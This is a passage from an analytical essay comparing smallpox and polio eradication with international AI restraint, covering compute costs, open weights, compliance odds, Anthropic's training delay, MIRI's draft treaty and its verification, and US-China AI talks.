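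The figure summarises *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), which covers five tests in mathematics, science and games of skill. Other ways of measuring give slower declines. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) adjusted providers' posted prices for quality and found that they roughly halved each year, so the $1 million use would still cost about $230,000 after two years. The price per completed task stopped falling, because newer models work through much more text before they answer. Roodman looked for the cheapest way to reach each score, which is closer to what a determined newcomer would do, but a real project consists of tasks rather than exam questions.

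These are all costs of running AI systems, not of training them. While those costs have fallen, spending at the frontier has risen. Anthropic's spending on computing has grown about ninetyfold since 2023, to an annual rate of nearly $40 billion, though some of that pays for serving customers. Building the best system of the day is becoming more expensive, even as it becomes cheaper to match what the best systems could do a year or two ago.

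The number of companies that could build a dangerous AI system depends on how advanced such a system must be. Very few will be able to build the first one if it must be far beyond today's systems, but many more will soon be able to if it need only be slightly better. As methods improve, more companies will probably become able to violate an agreement that sets a fixed limit. Scher's proposed treaty would therefore ban much AI research as well as large training projects.

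Downloads could increase the number of actors able to cause a catastrophe faster than falling costs do. Chinese developers publish the weights (the numbers that make up a trained system) of capable models, and anyone who has them can run the model without paying to train it. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. If a developer published the weights of a system capable of causing a catastrophe, anyone with suitable computers could cause one.

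Such a release would also be hard to reverse, because digital copies are far easier to make and hide than the vials of smallpox virus that laboratories overlooked. The weakest-link description fits AI well here, since one country that permits publication can undo the restraint of all the others without building anything more itself. Keeping weights secure from theft therefore helps to limit how many countries are in a position to do this.

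### How reliable each country has to be

An agreement among a few countries is not necessarily safer than one among many. Suppose 30 countries join and each has a 99 per cent chance of complying. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all comply is 0.99³⁰, or 74 per cent. With five countries that are each 90 per cent reliable, it is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent. The five would each need to be about 94 per cent reliable to match the 30.

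| Countries | Chance that each complies | Chance that all comply | Chance that all comply ten times in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90% | 59% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 99% | 95% | 61% |
| 30 | 90% | 4% | Almost none |
| 30 | 99% | 74% | 5% |

The last column applies if the percentages describe a single year and the agreement has to last for ten. A country that eliminated smallpox had little more to do once its neighbours had eliminated it too, but a country that could build a dangerous AI system has to decide every year not to. For a 90 per cent chance of ten years without a violation, each of five countries would have to be about 99.8 per cent reliable every year.

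Smallpox eradication also allowed second attempts, and it succeeded even though India failed at first. If a single superintelligence would be fatal, there would be no second attempt after a violation that produced one. But other countries may be able to intervene before a system is finished. Scher expects large data centres to be easy to find because of their size and electricity use, though he is less sure about small ones. If inspectors caught and stopped four out of five violations in time, the five countries that are each 90 per cent reliable would have a 90 per cent chance of avoiding a completed system, up from 59 per cent.

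The assumption that countries decide independently is the weakest part of the calculation. Governments watch one another, and one that suspects cheating may cheat too. The chance that all five countries complied would be 90 per cent if they always kept or broke the agreement together, and 50 per cent if no two ever broke it at the same time. Linked decisions make full compliance more likely for any given level of reliability, but when the agreement fails, all five may start building at once.

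### A company that waited six weeks

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Pretraining is the main stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. According to the passage StanislavKrym quotes, the delay was at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic mainly wanted to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches its developers' intentions. No incident had prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race this close.

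A day later, Lifland (2026) reported in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that modelling by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put the resulting delay in the arrival of dangerous capabilities at a median of two to three days. Lifland thinks this is slightly too low.

Lifland's estimate is for a delay in which Anthropic's own research and development continue. Anthropic can keep testing ideas on its existing models and use the results when pretraining starts, so most of the six weeks is not lost. The estimate therefore does not show that restraint by one company is useless because its rivals carry on. Testing the weakest-link claim would require a company to stop that research as well, and the time gained would then depend on how far behind the next company was.

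Estimates for other kinds of restraint support this reading. Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on more capable ones. According to Lifland, keeping to this wait while AI takes over AI research would postpone the full automation of that research by about two weeks, far more than the single six-week delay in pretraining would. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Even a 60-day wait would delay it by only about four months, because researchers would continue working with the previous model, which is nearly as good.

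A limit on research itself appears to have a much larger effect. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that if companies limited research on new capabilities to 15 per cent of their computing power from January 2027, they could delay the intelligence explosion by a year. The intelligence explosion is a period of very rapid progress driven by AI improving itself. All these estimates come from the AI Futures Project or use its model, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Nobody can observe what would have happened without a delay.

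The number of days gained also doesn't fully measure what Anthropic's decision achieved. If better security prevents theft of the weights, it keeps a new builder from appearing, which could matter more than a few days. Amodei also hopes that responsible practices will spread because companies compete for employees who care about them. But one commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. If so, the company gave up very little, and its decision is poor evidence of what would happen in a pause that required a larger sacrifice.

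Evidence about one company is also weak evidence about a whole country. Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If every American company stopped and Chinese developers kept their pace, the pause could last roughly that long before China caught up. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead allows, so China would probably have to slow down too.

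## What could bring capable countries into AI restraint

Outsiders brought many reluctant countries into the smallpox and polio campaigns by supplying what those countries lacked, but a government that expects to gain from building dangerous AI lacks nothing they could supply. The table compares the country that holds out longest in each case.

| | Smallpox | Polio | Dangerous AI |
|---|---|---|---|
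| What the last country gains if all take part | Usually a lot, though little for Ethiopia | No more paralysis and an eventual end to vaccination | Disputed, because it depends on how likely a catastrophe is |
| Why it stays out | Lack of skill, war or other priorities | Militants, distrust of the vaccine, or limits on who may deliver it | It expects an economic or military advantage |
| How visible non-compliance is | Very, because patients have a rash and survivors have scars | Barely, because about 199 in 200 infections paralyse nobody | Large data centres are visible, but research and copied weights are not |
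| Whether the task ends | Yes, apart from guarding the virus stocks | Yes, after at least ten more years of vaccination | Only when somebody can build such systems safely |

AI restraint has no fixed end. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's draft treaty, suggests lifting its limits once researchers have spent years successfully solving alignment problems, and says this may take decades. Until then, members would bear the cost of restraint every year, with no saving comparable to the one countries make when they stop vaccinating.

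### An advantage too large to buy out

In the three-country example with gains of 6, 6 and 3, each country pays 4 to take part, and a payment of slightly more than 1 brings the third one in. Suppose joining also means the third country must give up an advantage worth 5, such as a lead in military technology. It then loses 6 by joining. The other two have a joint surplus of only 4, so they cannot compensate it without ending up worse off than if they had never tried.

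With these values, universal restraint would leave the three countries worse off by a total of 2, so the refusal forfeits no joint gain. But an advantage over rivals comes partly at their expense. If the third country's restraint also spares each of the other two a loss of 1.5, their joint surplus rises to 7, which is enough to cover the payment.

Payments large enough to bring capable countries into an agreement would have to be enormous. Chatham House, a London think tank on international affairs, cites an estimate that the largest cloud-computing companies would invest $527 billion in 2026, about 24 times what the polio campaign has raised in forty years. Paying in advanced chips would help the recipient build the systems the agreement forbids, and China may not want them much anyway. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China had ordered few of the best Nvidia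 chips it is allowed to buy because it is developing its own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

How much a country sacrifices by stopping also depends on whether it is ahead. Suppose two rivals are in a race where the winner gains 10 and the loser loses 10. If their chances are equal, each can expect to gain nothing on average, so neither loses by stopping together. If one has a 70 per cent chance of winning, the race is worth 4 to that country and minus 4 to the other, so an agreement to stop hurts the leader and helps the follower.

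The two presidents' positions fit this pattern. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that at a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Donald Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi Jinping urged the two countries to coordinate on safety. This is weak evidence of what China would accept, since calling for coordination does not commit it to anything.

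The next table shows what might bring the third country in under different assumptions.

| The third country's situation | Value it puts on universal restraint | What it gives up | Result of joining | What could bring it in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the eradication example | 3 | 4 | −1 | A payment of slightly more than 1 |
| It also gives up an advantage worth 5 | 3 | 9 | −6 | No payment that the others' surplus of 4 could cover |
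| The others cut that advantage to 2 by denying it chips | 3 | 6 | −3 | A payment of slightly more than 3 |
| It keeps the advantage of 5 but comes to value restraint more | 10 | 9 | +1 | Assurance that the others will take part |

If the third country values universal restraint at 10, it joins without payment, but only if it is more than 90 per cent sure that both partners will comply, because it gives up 9 to gain 10. Each partner would have to be about 95 per cent reliable. A country that gives up 4 to gain 6 needs to be only a little more than two-thirds sure. One government's change of mind is therefore not enough unless governments can also check on one another.

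### Whether informed leaders would want a ban

Yudkowsky and Soares expect leaders who understand superintelligence to value restraint in this way. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on their book's website, they argue that such leaders would sign a treaty and help enforce it because they would fear for their own lives. They think people who expect a country to defect are imagining leaders who see a 95 per cent chance of great wealth and power and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone. They concede that some government might take that gamble.

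A government that put the risk of catastrophe at 5 per cent, and believed nobody else would build the AI system, would go ahead if it considered the catastrophe less than 19 times as bad as the prize was good. At a 25 per cent risk, it would go ahead only if it considered the catastrophe less than three times as bad. But if the government expects a rival to build an equally dangerous system anyway, stopping alone does little to protect it, whatever the risk.

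The behaviour of AI company heads is partial evidence of how people act when they know the risks. According to Scher and colleagues, Amodei has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong at 10 to 25 per cent, and Elon Musk has indicated that he takes part in the race because it would happen without him. Both men continue to build AI, so knowing of a large risk is evidently not enough to make people stop, though a credible agreement might remove Musk's reason for continuing. Company heads also stand to profit in ways that a president does not.

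Sceptics doubt that AI is so dangerous and that states would comply with limits on it. In the Lawfare article *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, McBride and Thierer (2025) call fears about AI's effect on democracy overblown and think AI is unlikely to create new chemical, biological or nuclear threats. They argue that countries cheat on treaties when their security or prosperity is at stake, so any limit the United States accepted would let its rivals catch up with or overtake it. They think the United States should talk to other countries about safety without accepting binding limits.

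Chatham House takes the risks more seriously but finds binding agreement close to impossible under present conditions. The United States can regulate its companies at home and has no incentive to do so by treaty. Both the United States and China believe that winning the race to superintelligence would give them an advantage no rival could match, and that losing it would threaten their existence.

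McBride and Thierer's warning about cheating fits both a prisoner's dilemma and a coordination game in which countries mistrust one another. In the coordination game, reliable inspection could keep countries participating. The history McBride and Thierer cite does not show which problem AI would present, and the answer probably depends on how dangerous leaders believe the systems to be.

Changing that belief would be hard. Kano resumed polio vaccination only after people its leaders trusted had vouched for the vaccine, and Chinese leaders have little reason to trust American campaigners. Scientists also disagree about the size of the risk. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38 per cent of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, far from the near-certainty in Yudkowsky and Soares's argument.

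Joint work by scientists whom both governments trust might do more to bring capable countries into AI restraint. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) calls for a system of AI safety centred on the United Nations. Zeng, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and Ó hÉigeartaigh, of the University of Cambridge, led the report for the World Internet Conference. Its contributors include staff of the Chinese technology companies Alibaba and Tencent as well as European academics, so Beijing could hardly dismiss it as foreign propaganda.

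A frightening event might change minds faster. Chatham House expects lasting rules to emerge, if at all, in response to a crisis. MIRI's *Summary* of its draft also lists a crisis or near miss among the things that could prompt governments to act. The two organisations disagree about what is possible today, but both think leaders could change course quickly. If they did, a treaty drafted beforehand would save time.

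### What MIRI's draft would require

MIRI's draft would create an Executive Council, at first made up of the United States and China, that would govern by unanimous agreement and oversee a technical body responsible for verification. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A pact between the two powers without enforcement elsewhere might last a couple of years before the next closest developer caught up.

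The main limit applies to the computing used to train a model, which developers measure in FLOP, or arithmetic operations. The draft prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval and monitoring, while smaller ones are unrestricted. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, or about four times the limit. People could keep using existing models, but companies would have to stop training new ones at scales they have already reached.

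A computing limit is a less natural common goal than zero cases of smallpox. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals whose suggested thresholds for regulation range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference. Negotiators could still settle on one figure, and the European Union's AI Act already uses 10²⁵ to identify models that pose a systemic risk. But any figure would be partly arbitrary, and each government would have an incentive to argue for one that spared its own companies.

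The right figure would also keep falling. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year as methods improve. After five years at that rate, a run of about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP would achieve what 10²⁴ does now, and it would need no approval under the draft's present limits.

For this reason the draft also restricts research into more efficient training methods and better AI chips, with exceptions for narrow uses such as medical diagnosis. It treats these restrictions as regrettable but necessary for the computing limit to last. It also acknowledges that the agreement would end the American lead, impose costs on industry and carry some risk of authoritarian abuse.

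A separate draft on the book's website, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is closer to WHO's system. Each member has one vote in a conference that adopts the budget, and members pay dues on a scale derived from the United Nations' scale. In 1966 a similar rule let developing countries commit rich countries' money to smallpox eradication. The draft's rule could do the same for AI inspections, but two powers that fear being outvoted would find MIRI's two-member council easier to accept.

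### A treaty that lets development continue

Scholefield and colleagues propose a less restrictive bargain, a conditional AI safety treaty. Above a computing threshold, developers would have to pass audits of their models, information security and risk management. An international network of AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, could pause development only if it found the risk unacceptable.

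A country gives up less by joining a conditional treaty, which requires a pause only once there is evidence of danger. In the three-country example, such a treaty might reduce the sacrificed advantage from 5 to 2, which would make a side payment feasible. Leaders also need not already share Yudkowsky and Soares's view to join.

The difficulty is that a government that wanted its company to continue could dispute almost any unfavourable test result. Britain's AI safety institute has said that evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. Scholefield and colleagues describe an argument by the researcher Righetti that a model that fails a test of a dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a model may answer hard questions about biology and still be of little help to someone trying to make a weapon.

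Righetti suggests designing tests that would convince policymakers, such as a controlled trial of whether people without training could make a biological weapon with a model's help. Miotti and Wasil would instead require developers to provide evidence that a system is safe, much as WHO did not take a country's word that it was free of smallpox. Uncertainty would then count against the developer, so a conditional treaty could become nearly as strict as a ban while evaluations remain poor.

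Some proposals in the review would allow the most advanced work only in a joint international laboratory. Countries would then share the advantage from that work rather than give it up, which might suit a country that fears losing the race. The current leader, however, would have to share an advantage it hoped to win alone.

### What inspectors would need to see

Inspectors under MIRI's draft would look for chips, much as smallpox searchers looked for patients. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. At first, inspectors would need ongoing physical access to tell whether the chips were training new models or only running existing ones. Interviews with researchers and protection for whistleblowers would help detect forbidden research, since perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands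 of people have the skills to do it.

McBride and Thierer doubt that states would allow the access to models, data and code that effective monitoring requires. Chatham House says that China cannot accept outside access to confidential model weights and training processes. This objection is weaker against an outright ban on large training runs, because inspectors would mainly need to confirm that none was taking place.

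The objection to intrusive inspections is much stronger against a treaty that allows AI training under conditions than against one that bans it. For a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, MIRI's draft requires the developer to hand over its code, give supervised access to its data and get approval from both American and Chinese inspectors on site. Scholefield and colleagues' treaty would need similar access for the world's most valuable models. Countries may therefore find inspections harder to accept under a treaty that requires them to give up less.

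Scher and colleagues expect each power to assume that the other is hiding chips, as both might suspect with smallpox virus, so the draft relies on intelligence agencies to find undeclared chips. Any member can also request an inspection at short notice, but the Executive Council must approve the request unanimously, so either power could apparently block an inspection of itself. The draft on the book's website requires only a majority of a 15-member council.

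### Pressure on countries outside

A post by MIRI sets out how the coalition would treat countries that did not join. These countries would lose access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. Members would ban imports of AI services from them and forbid their own citizens from assisting prohibited research anywhere. A country that seemed to be moving towards superintelligence could face sanctions, then cyber operations, and eventually the seizure or destruction of its hardware. The draft allows narrow military action as a last resort.

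Countries that stay out could plausibly be denied AI chips, because the supply depends on a few companies. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Chips also wear out, so a country would need new ones to replace those it already has. Unlike the travel rules for polio, a chip cutoff would hurt the governments and companies that decide whether to take part. In the three-country example, it would shrink the advantage of staying out.

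MIRI's precedents are less encouraging than it suggests. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons, and built nuclear weapons despite severe sanctions. The treaty has 191 members and probably kept the number of nuclear states down, but India, Pakistan and Israel acquired the weapons without joining. That is a respectable record if every prevented bomb makes the world safer, but an AI agreement could not allow even one failure if a single superintelligence would kill everyone.

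Iran, MIRI's other example, shows that outsiders can delay a nuclear programme by force, at the risk of war. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that risk and cite the American strike of June 2025 as a precedent. But a coalition that attacked a nuclear power would risk the sort of disaster it was trying to prevent.

Pressure of this kind therefore cannot create the agreement. It might bring in a medium-sized country that depends on trade with the United States and China, but only after those two have joined. Neither could force the other to join, and either could leave. A departing member would have to give a year's notice and help disable its large chip clusters, but nobody could enforce these obligations against the United States or China without a serious conflict.

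The United States already denies China the most advanced chips without offering restraint in return. In November 2026 its Commerce Department tightened the rules, including for overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind in making its own advanced chips. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh write that such controls have not effectively stopped AI from spreading and leave less room for cooperation. Both points may be true, since controls can slow a rival while making it less willing to let American inspectors in.

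### Where outside help still matters

Technical help did more for smallpox eradication than pressure did. It is still useful in a poorer country that hosts data centres for foreign developers, because the country may not have the staff to find out what those developers are running.

To join an agreement, such a country would need officials who can track imported chips, inspectors who can examine a data centre, and a law that allows them to shut it down. MIRI expects small countries to hesitate because monitoring is expensive relative to their economies. It proposes that richer members provide technical assistance and share the costs, and that the founding members do much of the early work. The sums would probably be small compared with what the companies spend on data centres.

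Capable countries could be drawn into AI restraint if joining brought them something they want. Chatham House observes that many developing countries care more about getting AI infrastructure than about regulating it, and MIRI proposes giving members supervised access to the coalition's computers for beneficial uses. Inspectors can monitor this access, and the benefit gives host countries a reason to let them stay.

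The draft on the book's website pays for inspections out of members' dues but leaves training and other capacity-building to voluntary contributions. The smallpox campaign waited years for voluntary money, so dues should probably cover inspectors' training too. Nigerian villages bargained for unrelated benefits, and hosts might learn to do the same by threatening to admit unmonitored chips. Donors would have more protection than Nigeria's government had, because they could withhold the chips.

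### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Trump and Xi agreed in Washington in September 2026 to set up a dialogue on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), both governments said they had scheduled the next exchange for November. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, though some experts thought the new working groups could stop problems from escalating.

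Before the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. But Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that the governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

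According to Bessent, the two presidents also agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He said this had "nothing to do with competition" and that American companies still needed to keep their lead. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* on 28 November that neither side had explained how this would work. McBride and Thierer had cited China's refusal to sign a non-binding text on military AI as a sign that it would not join such agreements. The understanding in Shenzhen weakens that argument a little, but it did not require either country to stop building anything.

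Thomas Greminger, who directs the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, argues in *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026) that a shared sense of threat can be enough to bring rivals together. He lists infectious disease among the precedents and favours a light framework with common definitions of extreme risk and minimum safeguards. The smallpox campaign is a better precedent for that modest aim than for a halt, because neither superpower had to give up anything it valued.

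The United Nations has created a forum open to every country. Its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance ended in Geneva on 7 July 2026 with calls for inclusive and collaborative governance, and a panel of 40 independent experts presented a report on AI's opportunities and risks, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, finds no consensus among governments and companies on the risks, the safeguards required or who should set them. New co-chairs are preparing a second dialogue.

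Everyone can attend the forum, but attendance creates no obligation to act. Chatham House fears that the need for consensus will reduce any text to what the most reluctant government accepts. A universal forum can still give smaller states information and a place to ask for help. But the decision to limit training depends far more on two governments than on the other members.

MIRI's suggested path to a treaty begins with a joint promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The United States and China would then open secure channels, disclose information about their most consequential systems and notify each other before major training runs. After that, they would negotiate verifiable limits. The incident channel is part of this sequence, but the announcements from Washington and Shenzhen do not require either country to report or limit training runs.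 Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. An agreement to give notice of large runs would test their intentions better than another statement of principle, because each country would have to tell its main rival something it would rather keep secret.
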